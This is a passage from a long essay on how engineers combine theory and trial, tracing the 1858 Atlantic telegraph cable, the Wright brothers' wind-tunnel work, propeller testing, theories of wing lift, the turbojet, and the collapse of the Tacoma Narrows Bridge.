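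The Newfoundland station took more than 16 hours to receive a 99-word message from Queen Victoria, partly because Whitehouse interrupted the transmission to look for a fault. When Newfoundland sent the message back, the Irish station read it on the mirror galvanometer in 67 minutes, according to Hunt's earlier article, *Scientists, engineers and Wildman Whitehouse* (1996). That rate, about one and a half words a minute, was closer to Thomson's figure of just under three than to the seven Whitehouse had told investors to expect, but the cable was damaged, so the result is not a fair test of either figure.

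Both stations had meanwhile been sending pulses from the induction coils. An engineer who tested the coils estimated the equivalent of at least 10,000 volts, because their sparks could jump a quarter of an inch, though many histories give 2,000. Whitehouse stopped using his coils regularly after a few days, but his assistant in Newfoundland continued. The Engineer's *September 1865 the failure of the Atlantic telegraph cable* attributes the ruined insulation to high voltage from the Newfoundland end.

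Signals from Ireland arrived much weaker than signals from Newfoundland, which suggested a leak nearer the Irish end. Hunt illustrates this with a leak ten miles from Ireland that has the same resistance as ten miles of cable. Current from Newfoundland divides equally there, and half reaches Ireland. Current from Ireland can escape through the leak or continue through 2,000 miles of cable, so only about a two-hundredth of it reaches Newfoundland. Whitehouse convinced himself that the fault lay in the Irish harbour and had a crew lift the cable there, against the board's orders. He also turned away an experienced telegrapher whom the board had sent to help. The directors dismissed him on 17 August and put Thomson in charge.

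On 31 August the British government used the cable to cancel orders for two regiments to sail from Canada, which saved about £50,000. From the next day the cable carried only isolated words. Thomson measured the resistance from the Irish end and concluded that the main fault lay 200 to 400 miles out, probably too deep to repair. Whitehouse had no standard resistances to compare the cable with and could only guess. In November the company replaced the section near the Irish shore with heavier cable, but this made no difference.

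### The inquiry and the cable of 1866

In 1859, after another expensive cable had failed in the Red Sea, the British government and the company set up a joint committee, which heard 42 witnesses. By April 1861, when it reported, companies and governments had laid 11,364 miles of undersea cable, but little more than 3,000 miles were working, according to an article of the time on Dickens Journals Online. The committee blamed the failures on causes that "might have been guarded against" by adequate preliminary investigation (quoted in PBS's *The Committee of Inquiry*). It recommended testing cables under water throughout manufacture and called for standard units of current and resistance.

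Hunt writes in *Redeeming Failure* (2020) that the report became the authoritative guide to British cable practice. The makers of the next Atlantic cable used very pure copper. An attempt to lay it in 1865 failed, but the cable of 1866 succeeded. IEEE's *Under the Waves* (2025) notes that the missing electrical standards and tests were in place by then. The budget had also been corrected. The engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel had reportedly said in 1856 that doing the job properly would cost about £2 million, and the eventual total was very close to that.

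### How much the failure vindicates theory

Whitehouse insisted that bad manufacture and rough handling had ruined the cable, and he had a strong case. Before the first voyage, half of the cable lay in the sun at Greenwich in temperatures of up to 88°F, and gutta-percha melted out of many miles of it. The makers cut out the worst sections, but in others the copper may have sunk towards one side of the softened insulation. The company then stored the cable through the winter in open sheds, because the water tanks it had built for the purpose leaked. Nobody tested the cable under water. The IET, a professional body for engineers, also lists damage from the laying machinery and calls the high voltages only "the final blow".

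Defenders such as Green (2011) think Whitehouse is remembered for his faults while his good work is forgotten. Hunt, who is less sympathetic, agrees that he made a convenient scapegoat. Field, Bright and the manufacturers arguably deserved as much of the blame, and the inquiry's members included the company's own secretary. Most of the other cables that had failed by 1861 had never been used with Whitehouse's coils, which also supports his case.

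His claim that his instruments would have worked well on a sound cable is much harder to believe. In August 1857, before laying began, his apparatus took 16 minutes to send 20 words through the full length of the cable. After a winter of improvements he reported four words a minute, but an electrician who watched many of the trials thought the true rate was closer to one.

Thomson was therefore right about signalling, but his theory had little to do with why the cable failed. His equation describes a perfectly insulated wire, so it leaves out insulation failure. A company that followed the law of squares exactly, with a thick conductor and low-voltage batteries, could still have lost its cable if a week of hot weather in Greenwich damaged the insulation.

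The case against Whitehouse's method is stronger than the case against his coils. He varied parameters carefully and systematically, as Smeaton had on his experimental steam engine, but Smeaton could directly measure what he cared about, the work an engine did with its coal. Whitehouse could not test a thick conductor on the seabed, so he tested three thin ones on land, and he needed a theory to know that these were not equivalent to the thick one. The company could afford only one cable, so he could not find out by laying another.

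Some of Thomson's contributions to later cables came from measurement rather than from his equation. Like almost everyone else, he had assumed that all reasonably pure copper wire conducted about equally well. In 1857 he tested samples and found that one maker's wire conducted nearly twice as well as another's. Most of the Atlantic cable was finished by then, but he persuaded the board to specify the conductivity of the copper in the 900 miles it still had to order. The manufacturer first said that testing so much wire was impossible, then agreed to do it for £42 a mile instead of £40.

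## Aircraft from the Wright brothers to the jet engine

Orville and Wilbur Wright, bicycle makers in Dayton, Ohio, could test their designs repeatedly, whereas the Atlantic Telegraph Company could afford only one cable. The brothers made nearly a thousand glides in the autumn of 1902 alone, and when a landing damaged the glider, they repaired it and carried it back up the sand hill. They had planned on inexpensive trials from the start because they thought earlier experimenters had failed mainly for lack of practice. Otto Lilienthal, the German gliding pioneer, had spent about five hours in the air over five years before a crash killed him in 1896. In *The Early History of the Airplane*, a 2008 reissue of the brothers' own accounts, Wilbur remarks that nobody would think a cyclist safe in city traffic after so little riding.

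### The Wrights' missing lift

The brothers did not begin as tinkerers. They designed their first gliders from a published formula for lift:

L = k × S × V² × C

L is the lift in pounds, S is the wing area in square feet and V is the wind speed in miles per hour. Smeaton's coefficient, k, is the force in pounds that a one-mile-an-hour wind exerts on a flat plate of one square foot facing it. C is the ratio of the wing's lift to the force on a flat plate of the same area, and Lilienthal had published a table of its values for a curved wing at different angles to the wind. The Wrights set k to 0.005, a value that went back to John Smeaton, the engineer who had measured Newcomen's engines.

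Their glider of 1901 had 308 square feet of wing. For an angle of three degrees Lilienthal's table gave 0.545, so a wind of 17 miles per hour should have produced

0.005 × 308 × 17² × 0.545 = 243 pounds

of lift, just enough for the glider and a pilot, who together weighed 240 pounds. In practice the glider could not hold up even its own 100 pounds at that angle. The lift was barely a third of what the brothers had calculated.

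*Some Aeronautical Experiments* (1901), Wilbur Wright's lecture to the Western Society of Engineers, reviews the possible causes of the glider's low lift. The brothers had ruled out leaky cloth by comparing an airproofed surface with an untreated one. They thought their wind gauge read nearly 15 per cent too high. They also suspected Smeaton's coefficient and Lilienthal's figure for three degrees, which was nearly 50 per cent higher than their own first measurements.

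Published values of the coefficient ranged from 0.0027 to 0.005, according to NASA. The Wrights settled on 0.0033. The modern value is

k = 1.28 × ½ × 0.00237 × (88/60)² = 0.00327

where 1.28 is the drag coefficient of a flat plate, 0.00237 is the density of air in slugs per cubic foot, and 88/60 converts miles per hour into feet per second. Smeaton's figure therefore overstated lift by about half. Applying the corrections one after another to the glider of 1901 gives:

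| Correction | Calculated lift (pounds) |
|---|---|
| None | 243 |
| Smeaton's coefficient of 0.0033 | 160 |
| Wind gauge reading 15 per cent high | 121 |
| Lilienthal's figure 50 per cent too high | 81 |

The final figure is a third of the first, which matches what the brothers had found, but partly by luck. The last correction was an early estimate, and the Wrights later decided that Lilienthal's table was fairly accurate for the wing he had measured. Their own wings were a different shape, only about three times as long as they were deep from front to back, and nobody had a theory for predicting how much this mattered.

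The Wright brothers decided to stop relying on other people's data and built a small wind tunnel. According to *The 1901 Wright Wind Tunnel*, they quickly tested more than 200 wing shapes, made from sheet steel built up with wax, and studied 57 closely. For nearly 50 of these, they recorded the forces at angles from 0 to 45 degrees in steps of 2.5 degrees. They used systematic parameter variation, changing the curvature, thickness and outline of the wings to find out the effect of each.

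The Wright brothers measured more pressure on a square plate at 30 degrees to the wind than at 45, which looked like a mistake because it contradicted all earlier measurements. They tested the result with a weather vane made of two plates set 80 degrees apart, so that each plate was at 40 degrees when the vane pointed straight into the wind. If a gust turned the vane slightly, putting one plate at 39 degrees and the other at 41, the wind would push it straight again according to ordinary tables. According to the Wrights' tables, the wind would push it farther round, until the plates stood at roughly 30 and 50 degrees. The vane behaved as their tables predicted.

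The glider of 1902 had about the same wing area as its predecessor, but its wings were much longer and narrower, and it flew as the brothers had predicted from their wind tunnel data. They had more trouble with control. The pilot could twist the wings so that one side met the wind at a steeper angle, which should have lifted that side, but in free flight the steeper wing also had more drag, slowed down and dropped. A fixed vertical tail made the machine more dangerous, and the brothers solved the problem only by making the tail movable and linking it to the twist of the wings. Even then, their powered machines sometimes rolled over in tight turns until September 1905. The brothers discovered these faults by flying, since tests on a single motionless wing could not reveal them.

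### Calculated propellers and Langley's collapse

The Wrights expected to borrow a theory of propellers from marine engineers for their powered airplane, but found that after a century of ships' propellers the engineers had only empirical rules. The brothers couldn't afford a long series of trials, so they worked out a theory themselves. They treated a propeller blade as a wing that travels along a spiral, which let them use their wind tunnel tables to find the force on it. But the force depends on the blade's angle to the air, which depends on how fast the blade is turning, how fast the airplane is moving forward and how fast the propeller is already throwing air backwards. The brothers argued about this for months, sometimes switching sides without getting any closer to agreement.

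The Wrights reported that their first propellers turned 66 per cent of the power they received into useful work, about a third more than earlier experimenters had achieved. An estimate published by the University of Houston puts the efficiency at about 73 per cent. The brothers had turned to theory when trials became too expensive, and they described these propellers as "built entirely from calculation". This may be a slight exaggeration, because *1903 Wright Propellers* reports that they tested 28-inch models in a second wind tunnel in January 1903. Still, the propellers are a good example of principled design by two men whom Landauer and Dumais cite as examples of trial and error.

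When the Wright brothers could easily measure something, they did. Octave Chanute, an engineer who advised them, warned that the chains driving the propellers might waste 20 per cent of the engine's power. The brothers had allowed for 5 per cent. They hung a chain over a sprocket, loaded both ends with bags of sand, and measured how much extra weight it took to move the chain. The measured loss was 5 per cent, matching their allowance. On 17 December 1903 the airplane made four flights, the longest lasting 59 seconds.

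Nine days before the Wright brothers' first powered flight, an airplane built by Samuel Langley fell into the Potomac River for the second time. Langley was secretary of the Smithsonian Institution and the author of a famous book of aerodynamic measurements, and the War Department had given him $50,000. Although he was a scientist and the Wrights were mechanics, he seems to have calculated less than they did. His small unmanned models had flown well in 1896, and for the full-size machine he "simply scaled up the smaller models", as the historian Peter Jakab told Smithsonian magazine. Making every part of an airplane four times as long, wide and thick multiplies its weight by 64 but the cross-section of each spar by only 16, and the bending stress in the wings quadruples.

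Langley blamed the launching gear, which had caught on the airplane, and he may have been partly right. But NASA engineers who tested the restored wings in 1981 found them so flexible that twisting under load probably caused the collapse. Engineers in Toronto tested models of the wings in 2004 and concluded that the airplane could not have survived its launch. Langley had not accounted for twisting, and his small models had flown under loads too light to reveal it. The aircraft builder Glenn Curtiss flew the machine in 1914 after strengthening the wings, but it made only short hops with the original engine. It flew for miles after he fitted an 80-horsepower engine.

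### The Stanford propeller tests

The Wrights needed propellers for only one airplane, but by the First World War manufacturers needed them for many combinations of engine and airframe, and few had months to work out the theory for each. In the winter of 1916–17 two engineers at Stanford University, William Durand and Everett Lesley, built a wind tunnel to test large numbers of propellers. Durand explained in *Experimental Research on Air Propellers* that they aimed to test models spaced regularly across the whole range of likely designs and to derive figures that designers could use.

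The first report covered 48 models, each three feet across. The blades were straight or curved like a saber, narrow or wide, and flat or hollow on the face that pushes the air. These choices gave eight families of six propellers each. Propellers within a family differed only in their pitch or in how the pitch varied along the blade. Pitch is the distance a propeller would advance in one turn if it moved through the air like a screw through wood. Because the models covered every combination, Durand and Lesley could see the effect of a wider blade at each pitch, and whether that effect was the same for curved and straight blades.

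They measured the thrust with a lever and weights, and the turning force by how far it twisted a coiled spring in the drive shaft. Once per turn, the electrical contacts on each side of the spring closed a circuit if both touched their brushes at the same instant. The operator moved one brush round the shaft until a telephone receiver clicked, and the distance moved gave the twist.

To apply these results to a full-size propeller, a designer uses the ratio

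v/(nD)

where v is the airplane's speed, n is the number of turns per second and D is the propeller's diameter. Two propellers of the same shape with the same ratio meet the air at the same angles. Take a nine-foot propeller that turns 25 times a second on an airplane flying at 100 miles per hour, or 147 feet per second. The ratio is 147/(25 × 9) = 0.65. In a wind of 40 miles per hour, a three-foot model has the same ratio when it turns 30 times a second, so the designer can measure the model at that speed and scale up its thrust and power.

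Walter Vincenti, an aeronautical engineer who later became a historian, devoted a chapter of *What Engineers Know and How They Know It* (1990) to these tests. He argued that engineers use systematic parameter variation to work around the lack of a usable theory. A designer with the Stanford results could start with an engine's power and an airplane's intended speed, then choose a propeller's diameter and pitch with a fair idea of its efficiency. The designer did not need to know how air moved around the blades. Vincenti regarded this as a kind of knowledge that belongs to engineering and does not come from applying science.

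The method depended on a little theory. The ratio v/(nD) comes from working out how physical quantities must combine for their units to balance, and without it the results would apply only to three-foot propellers. The ratio does not account for how close the blade tips come to the speed of sound, which is about 1,100 feet per second. In the example, the tips of the full-size propeller move at about 720 feet per second and those of the model at only 290, so trouble that begins near the speed of sound would not appear in the model.

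After testing 80 propellers, Durand and Lesley also checked whether a theory could have replaced their measurements. For their *Comparison of Model Propeller Tests with Airfoil Theory*, a colleague at the California Institute of Technology measured the lift and drag of 48 small wings that matched sections of the propeller blades. Durand and Lesley treated each blade as a row of such wings, much as the Wrights had done, and calculated how the whole propeller should perform. They left out several corrections, including one for air that is already moving when it reaches the propeller, because there was no generally accepted theory of how large these should be. They hoped the resulting errors would be regular enough to remove with one simple adjustment.

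Of 300 calculated values for the power a propeller absorbs, 153 were too low and 147 too high. The average error was 7.6 per cent for power and 3.2 percentage points for efficiency. The calculation tended to give too little power for narrow blades and too much for wide ones, but the errors otherwise followed no useful pattern. Durand and Lesley concluded that the simple theory was good only for rough estimates and comparisons.

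Durand and Lesley then compared their model propellers with full-size ones in flight. In 1924 Lesley directed flights with five propellers on one airplane, and Durand tested matching models at Stanford. Nobody could put a balance between the propeller and the airplane to measure thrust, so Lesley's team first measured the airplane's drag in glides during which the propeller produced almost no thrust. They then calculated the thrust in powered flight from the speed and the rate of climb. Durand and Lesley's *Comparison of Tests on Air Propellers in Flight with Wind Tunnel Model Tests* (1926) reports that efficiency in flight was close to that of the models, but that thrust and power were both 6 to 10 per cent higher in flight. The engine lost about 3.5 per cent of its power during the tests, so the flight figures were somewhat uncertain.

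The model results therefore differed from the full-size results by about as much as the theoretical predictions differed from the model results. But the model figures were always too low, so a designer could easily correct them by adding 8 per cent.

### Why a wing lifts

Manufacturers built tens of thousands of airplanes before scientists agreed on why wings lift, so for the theory of lift, LeCun is right that the airplane came first. The sociologist David Bloor tells the story in *The Enigma of the Aerofoil* (2011), mostly as a dispute between British and German theorists.

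The Germans explained lift by circulation, which measures how far the air goes around a wing as well as past it. To calculate the circulation, draw a closed loop around a slice of the wing, multiply the speed of the air along each piece of the loop by the length of that piece, and add the results. Pieces where the air moves against the direction of travel count as negative. Suppose a wing two metres from front to back is flying at 50 metres per second. The air passes over the top at 55 metres per second and underneath at 45. The circulation is

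Γ = (55 × 2) − (45 × 2) = 20 square metres per second

No air actually travels in a circle around the wing. The flow is the same as a steady stream at 50 metres per second with a rotation of 5 metres per second added to it. The lift on each metre of the wing's length is then

lift per metre = air density × speed × circulation = 1.2 × 50 × 20 = 1,200 newtons

which is about the weight of 122 kilograms. Bernoulli's law gives the same answer. The difference in speed makes the pressure underneath the wing 600 newtons per square metre higher than the pressure on top, and each metre of wing has two square metres of surface.

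The formula is useful only if a designer can find the circulation without measuring it. In 1902 Wilhelm Kutta, a German mathematician, assumed a circulating flow and obtained good predictions of lift, as Starr notes in a review of *The Enigma of the Aerofoil*. Kutta's key idea was that the air leaves the sharp rear edge of the wing smoothly, without whipping around it. Only one value of the circulation allows this. For a thin flat wing it is

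Γ = π × (front-to-back length) × speed × sin(angle)

A flat wing of the size in the example would need an angle of about 3.7 degrees to produce a circulation of 20.

The English engineer Frederick Lanchester had proposed much the same explanation in the 1890s, but he wrote obscurely and gave no way to calculate the lift. He had also gone to a technical school, and the Cambridge mathematicians who dominated British aerodynamics looked down on him, according to Flying magazine's review of Bloor's book.

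The mathematicians also had a serious objection to the circulation theory, which treated air as a perfect fluid, one with no internal friction. William Thomson, whose theory of cables had been right about signalling, had proved in 1869 that in such a fluid the circulation around any loop of moving fluid never changes. An airplane at rest has no circulation around its wings, so under the theory's own assumptions it could never acquire any.

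The British based their alternative on work by the physicist Lord Rayleigh. In this model, the air breaks away from the front and rear edges of a tilted plate and leaves a wake of dead air behind it. The plate rises because the pressure on its front is higher than in the wake. The mathematics was as sophisticated as the Germans', but the predicted lift was far too small. For a flat plate at five degrees, Rayleigh's formula gives less than a quarter of the lift Kutta's does.

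Ludwig Prandtl, who led the German work at Göttingen, answered the objection about friction by arguing that air has so little friction that it matters only in a thin boundary layer next to the wing. Outside this layer, the equations for a perfect fluid work well. When the wing starts to move, air from the boundary layer leaves the rear edge and rolls up into a vortex. The vortex stays behind on the runway, and an equal and opposite circulation remains around the wing.

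The British saw Prandtl's approach as a patchwork. They wanted to derive lift from the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluids with friction, and to explain stalling, when a wing tilts too steeply and loses much of its lift. Nobody could solve the equations for a wing. Prandtl limited himself to the small angles at which airplanes normally fly. As late as 1925 the British theorist Richard Southwell told the Royal Aeronautical Society that "we have next to no idea" why a wing lifts. By then Prandtl's methods had solved the problem for nearly every practical purpose.

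The war partly explains the delay, because German publications did not reach Britain until it ended. But the British had known about the circulation theory before the war and found it unattractive and unhelpful, according to the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science's *Rival Theories of Aerofoil, 1904–26*, which summarises Bloor's research. Bloor looks for the cause in the two groups' training. The leading British theorists had learned mathematical physics at Cambridge. The Germans were mathematically skilled engineers from technical colleges, who could accept a theory with a gap in its foundations if it gave good answers. British opinion changed in about 1926, largely through the efforts of Hermann Glauert, an Englishman with a German father.

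The British correctly saw that the theory had a gap, but they were wrong to think it therefore could not help designers. They were waiting for a complete causal explanation when the Germans already had a predictive model.

Prandtl's model predicted things that designers badly wanted to know. Kutta's formula treats a wing as endlessly long. On a real wing, high-pressure air below escapes around the tips towards the low pressure above, and trails behind in two vortices. Making these vortices takes energy, which the airplane experiences as extra drag. Prandtl showed how to calculate it. For a wing with the best possible distribution of lift, the extra drag is

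D = L² / (½ρv² × πb²)

where ρ is the density of the air and b is the wingspan. If the wing in the earlier example is 10 metres long and carries 12,000 newtons, this drag is about 306 newtons. If the designer lengthens the wing to 12 metres and keeps the lift the same, the drag falls to 212 newtons. A designer could make this comparison on paper, before building either wing.

The formula also explains why the Wrights' short, deep wings of 1901 did so badly, and it let engineers use measurements on a wing of one shape to predict the performance of another. It showed that one of Langley's best-known conclusions was only half true. He had held that the faster an airplane flies, the less power it needs, and in 1910 the Smithsonian chose this "Langley Law" for a memorial tablet. A critic attacked the law in a *Letter to the Editor* as a fallacy that every aeronautical engineer recognised. The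 drag from the tip vortices does fall as speed rises, but friction and the drag of the airplane's frame increase with the square of the speed, so above a certain speed the power required rises steeply.

### Whittle, von Ohain and the turbojet

Better aerodynamic theory led designers to expect that a smooth, well-shaped airplane could fly at close to the speed of sound. It also gave them reason to think that a propeller could not take it there. Consider a propeller three metres across that turns 25 times a second. Its tips move around the circle at 236 metres per second. If the airplane is also flying forward at 200 metres per second, or about 450 miles per hour, the speed of the tips through the air is

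√(236² + 200²) = 309 metres per second

At an altitude of 11 kilometres, sound travels at about 295 metres per second. The propeller tips would be moving faster than sound, and shock waves would greatly increase their drag.

In 1928 Frank Whittle, a 21-year-old cadet at the Royal Air Force college at Cranwell, wrote a thesis about flying at 500 miles per hour in the thin air at high altitude. The fighters of the time flew at less than half that speed. Whittle considered rockets and a fan driven by a piston engine, and by early 1930 he had applied for a patent on a turbojet. In this engine a rotating compressor squeezes the incoming air, fuel burns in it continuously, and the hot gas spins a turbine that is used only to drive the compressor. The gas then leaves at high speed, and the reaction pushes the airplane forward. Hans von Ohain, a young physicist from Göttingen, had a similar idea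 independently a few years later.

Propeller airplanes were still improving quickly, raising the world speed record from 407 miles per hour in 1931 to 469 in 1939. Builders who looked only at their own results had no reason to give up propellers. The historian Edward Constant, in *The Origins of the Turbojet Revolution* (1980), named this situation a "presumptive anomaly". An ordinary anomaly is a failure in use, whereas a presumptive anomaly appears when science implies that a technology will fail under conditions it has not yet met, or that a very different technology would do much better. Constant argued that this is why the turbojet came from people outside the engine industry, who knew the new aerodynamics and had no commitment to pistons.

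Jets had looked bad in earlier calculations. In 1923 Edgar Buckingham, a physicist at the US Bureau of Standards, worked out that at 250 miles per hour a jet would burn about four times as much fuel as a propeller for the same useful power. He had a different kind of jet engine in mind, with a piston engine to compress the air, but any jet is wasteful at low speed. If an engine takes in air at the airplane's speed v and throws it out backwards at speed u, then, ignoring the small mass of the fuel, the fraction of the jet's energy that helps to move the airplane is

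2v / (u + v)

With an exhaust speed of 500 metres per second, a jet's propulsive efficiency is 37 per cent at 250 miles per hour and 62 per cent at 500. Buckingham noted that jets become less wasteful as speed increases. He rejected them for the speeds then expected, and Whittle was interested in higher ones, so their conclusions do not conflict.

The harder problem was to make a gas turbine that produced any useful power, because the compressor uses most of the power the turbine delivers. Suppose the turbine in a perfect engine delivers 300 units of power and the compressor needs 200, which leaves 100. If each is only 80 per cent efficient, the turbine delivers 240 units and the compressor needs 250, so the engine cannot keep running. If each is 90 per cent efficient, about 48 units are left over. In 1926 Alan Griffith, a British engineer, argued that existing compressors and turbines were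 inefficient because their blades were stalled, and that designers should shape each blade like a wing. The theory of lift thus helped make the gas turbine look feasible.

The British Air Ministry was not persuaded, and for several years Whittle had almost no money. His first engine ran in April 1937. It soon sped up out of control because leaked fuel had collected inside it and kept burning after he closed the valve. Aerodynamic theory was little help with keeping a flame alight in such fast-moving air, and Whittle's team tried one combustion chamber after another until 1940, when engineers at the oil company Shell supplied a design that worked. Von Ohain avoided the problem at first by burning hydrogen, which ignites much more easily than liquid fuel. With money from the aircraft manufacturer Ernst Heinkel, he got ahead of Whittle. An airplane with von Ohain's engine flew in August 1939,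 and one with Whittle's flew in May 1941.

Like Diesel, the jet engine's inventors started from theory and then needed years of tinkering. The prediction that propellers would limit an aircraft's speed was broadly right. In November 1945 a British jet, the Gloster Meteor, raised the speed record to 606 miles per hour. But the limit was less absolute than it had seemed. The Soviet Tu-95 bomber of the 1950s, with swept wings and large, slow-turning propellers, could reach about 570 miles per hour.

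Jet engines also made it practical to think about flying faster than sound, where designers had a new theory but almost no experience. In January 1946 Allen Puckett of the California Institute of Technology used the theory to calculate the drag of thin triangular wings. Such a wing is thickest along a ridge. Puckett found that moving the ridge forward past a certain point should reduce the drag sharply.

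Vincenti, who was then running a supersonic wind tunnel for the US government, built two of these wings and tested them at about one and a half times the speed of sound. One had its ridge halfway back and the other a fifth of the way back. In *The Experimental Assessment of Engineering Theory as a Tool for Design*, Vincenti (2001) recalls that the team was surprised to find that the wing with the forward ridge had more drag.

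Puckett's theory left out friction, so Vincenti's team suspected the boundary layer. Friction is much lower where this layer flows smoothly than where it is turbulent. The team coated the wings with a mostly glycerin mixture, which dries more slowly under smooth flow. After running the wind tunnel, they dusted the wings with talcum powder, which stuck where the surface was still wet. The flow was smooth over only about a quarter of the surface of the wing with the forward ridge, compared with three-quarters on the other.

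Engineers already knew from slower flight that the boundary layer tends to become turbulent where the pressure rises towards the back of a wing. Puckett's theory predicted a large region of rising pressure behind a forward ridge, which made the calculated drag so low. This region reduced the drag from pressure but increased the drag from friction by more.

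## The Tacoma Narrows Bridge and the limits of a correct theory

Vincenti's team found the gap in Puckett's theory in a wind tunnel. Bridge engineers discovered a gap in their own theory when wind destroyed a new suspension bridge over the Tacoma Narrows in Washington State, four months after it opened in July 1940. Its designer, Leon Moisseiff, had relied on deflection theory, which accurately describes how suspension bridges carry weight and which engineers still use.

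### How a heavy cable stiffens a bridge

In a suspension bridge, cables hang between towers and hold up the deck. A heavy truck on one half of the bridge pulls the cables down there and lifts them on the other half, so the deck bends into an S. To limit this bending, 19th-century builders ran stiffening trusses, deep frameworks of timber or metal, along the deck. According to *Theory and History of Suspension Bridge Design from 1823 to 1940* (1993), the older theories treated the stiffened deck much like an ordinary beam, so long spans seemed to need deep trusses.

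Josef Melan, an Austrian engineer, worked out how much the cables themselves resist bending. A tight clothesline is harder to push out of line than a slack one, and the weight of a bridge keeps its cables tight. Their horizontal pull is

H = wL²/8f

where w is the bridge's weight per unit of length, L is the span and f is the sag of the cables. Now suppose a load bends the deck into waves of length λ and height v. The load per unit of length that holds it in that shape is roughly

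load = H(2π/λ)²v + EI(2π/λ)⁴v

where EI is the stiffness of the trusses or girders. The first term is the resistance of the cables, which the older theories ignored, and the second is the resistance of the girders.

At Tacoma the cables supplied nearly all the resistance to vertical deflection under traffic. Song, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Vertical and torsional vibrations before the collapse of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge*, give figures that put the horizontal cable tension H at about 117 million newtons and the girders' bending stiffness EI at 31.5 billion newton square metres. For a single wave as long as the 853-metre main span, the cables supply 68 times as much resistance as the girders. Deeper girders would have required a lot more steel and done little to help the bridge carry traffic.

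Moisseiff had translated Melan's work and applied it to the Manhattan Bridge in New York. Over the next 30 years, designers made their decks much shallower:

| Bridge | Main span (feet) | Depth of truss or girder (feet) | Span divided by depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williamsburg, 1903 (older theory) | 1,600 | 40 | 40 |
| Manhattan, 1909 | 1,470 | 25 | 59 |
| George Washington, 1931 | 3,500 | none | – |
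| Golden Gate, 1937 | 4,200 | 25 | 168 |
| Bronx-Whitestone, 1939 | 2,300 | 11 | 209 |
| Tacoma Narrows, 1940 | 2,800 | 8 | 350 |

Clark Eldridge, a state engineer, had first designed a Tacoma bridge with a 2,600-foot span and trusses 25 feet deep. He estimated its cost at $11 million, which the federal Public Works Administration thought too much. STRUCTURE magazine's *Galloping Gertie, Part 1* (2022) describes how Moisseiff replaced the trusses with solid steel girders and lengthened the main span "to stiffen the bridge". A longer span could do this because, with flatter cables, a deck of the same weight pulls the cables 30 per cent tighter. The government approved $6.4 million.

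The new deck was also very narrow, with 39 feet between the cables, or 1/72 of the span. Three engineers who reviewed the design did not have time to check the stresses, but they expressed full confidence in Moisseiff and thought the span could safely be even longer. Another reviewer recommended widening the bridge, but the state did not widen it.

### Roebling's rules

Nearly a century earlier John Roebling, who later designed the Brooklyn Bridge, had studied why suspension bridges fell down. In *Report and plan for a wire suspension bridge* (1846), he blamed "the undulations of a very flexible floor", which rose and fell in high winds until the shocks broke the suspenders. His remedy was "Weight, Girders, Trusses, and Stays" (quoted in Petroski, 2007). Weight makes the deck hard to move, girders and trusses help it keep its shape, and stays, which are extra cables running diagonally to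 the deck, limit any motion that begins.

In 1847 Roebling and a rival, Charles Ellet, each offered to bridge the Ohio at Wheeling. Roebling wanted a main span of no more than 600 feet, with stays. The directors preferred Ellet's plan for a single 1,010-foot span with no stiffening truss. A storm destroyed the bridge in 1854. *Speech by D. B. Steinman about Suspension Bridge* (1956) quotes a reporter's account of the floor twisting until about half of it was nearly upside down, "each vibration giving it increased momentum". Roebling's railway bridge at Niagara opened in 1855, and his *Report on the Condition of the Niagara Railway Suspension Bridge* (1860) found it as stiff after five years of trains as when it was new. Edward Serrell, who built another bridge on the Niagara River, removed its wind cables during an ice jam in 1864. A storm destroyed the bridge before he had put them back,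 according to STRUCTURE magazine.

Roebling did use theory. He calculated that a hurricane would push sideways on one span of his Cincinnati bridge with a force of 80 tons, and *Navier's 1823 Memoire*, by Gasparini and Buonopane, traces the influence of a French theory of suspension bridges on his designs. But he had no theory of how a steady wind starts a deck moving, so he took his rules for that from wrecked bridges.

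Later designers dropped his precautions one at a time. After the Brooklyn Bridge they left out the stays but kept deep trusses. The George Washington Bridge had no truss at all, but its wide, heavy deck kept it steady. The Tacoma deck was light, shallow and narrow. By then the leading designers blamed the early collapses on heavy traffic and poor workmanship. The Washington State Department of Transportation's *Tacoma Narrows Bridge history* quotes the historian David Billington's remark that there was "almost no recognition that wind created vertical movement at all".

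Deflection theory had correctly shown that bridges did not need deep trusses to carry traffic. But the trusses had also protected bridges from the wind, and nobody had calculated how deep they had to be to do that.

### Four months of warnings

The deck began to bounce before it was finished. STRUCTURE magazine reports movements of 48 inches in winds of only 3 to 4 miles per hour. Drivers saw oncoming cars disappear behind waves in the deck, and people called the bridge Galloping Gertie. Moisseiff told the bridge authority that two of his other bridges moved in the same way, though less. Eldridge assured a newspaper that the bounce was harmless because the center span was designed to rise and fall by 10 feet or more as the temperature changed, but that movement took months and the bounce took a few seconds.

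The authority installed hydraulic buffers and tied the side spans to concrete blocks with cables, which snapped in the first storm. Frederick Farquharson, an engineering professor at the University of Washington, tested a 54-foot model in a wind tunnel. He suggested cutting holes in the solid girders to let the wind through, or covering them with rounded shields to deflect it. The authority chose the shields and had ordered the steel by early November.

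On the morning of 7 November the deck was rising and falling 38 times a minute, and by 10 o'clock the wind had reached 42 miles per hour. A few minutes later the deck abruptly switched to twisting about its center line 12 times a minute, tilting up to 45 degrees each way. Three people crawled to safety. The only casualty was a dog, which bit Farquharson when he tried to rescue it from an abandoned car. *The Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapse* (Olson, Wolf and Hook, 2015) records that 600 feet of roadway fell at 11:02 and nearly all the rest of the center span about six minutes later.

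The coefficient that the Wrights corrected gives a pressure of less than 6 pounds per square foot on a flat surface in a wind of 42 miles per hour. Roebling had allowed for 30 pounds per square foot.

### Why the deck twisted

Two days after the collapse, the *New York Times* attributed it to resonance, and physics textbooks repeated the explanation for decades. Resonance happens when an outside force repeats in time with an object's natural rhythm, as when someone pushes a child on a swing. Wind can supply such a force, because air passing a blunt object sheds vortices alternately from its two edges.

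In *Resonance, Tacoma Narrows bridge failure, and undergraduate physics textbooks* (1991), Billah and Scanlan pointed out that in a 42-mile-per-hour wind, a motionless deck of that shape sheds vortices about once a second, but the bridge took five seconds to complete each twist. The two frequencies would have matched only if the wind had dropped to about 8 miles per hour.

Billah and Scanlan argued that the twisting was self-excited, meaning that the motion of the deck itself created the force that kept it going. When the deck tilts, air breaks away from its upwind edge and forms a large vortex, which drifts across the deck and pushes on it. In a light wind, these pushes mostly oppose the twisting. Above a certain wind speed they mostly reinforce it, so each twist draws energy from the wind and makes the next one larger. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe this with a simple equation:

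θ″ + (b − a)θ′ + ω²θ = 0

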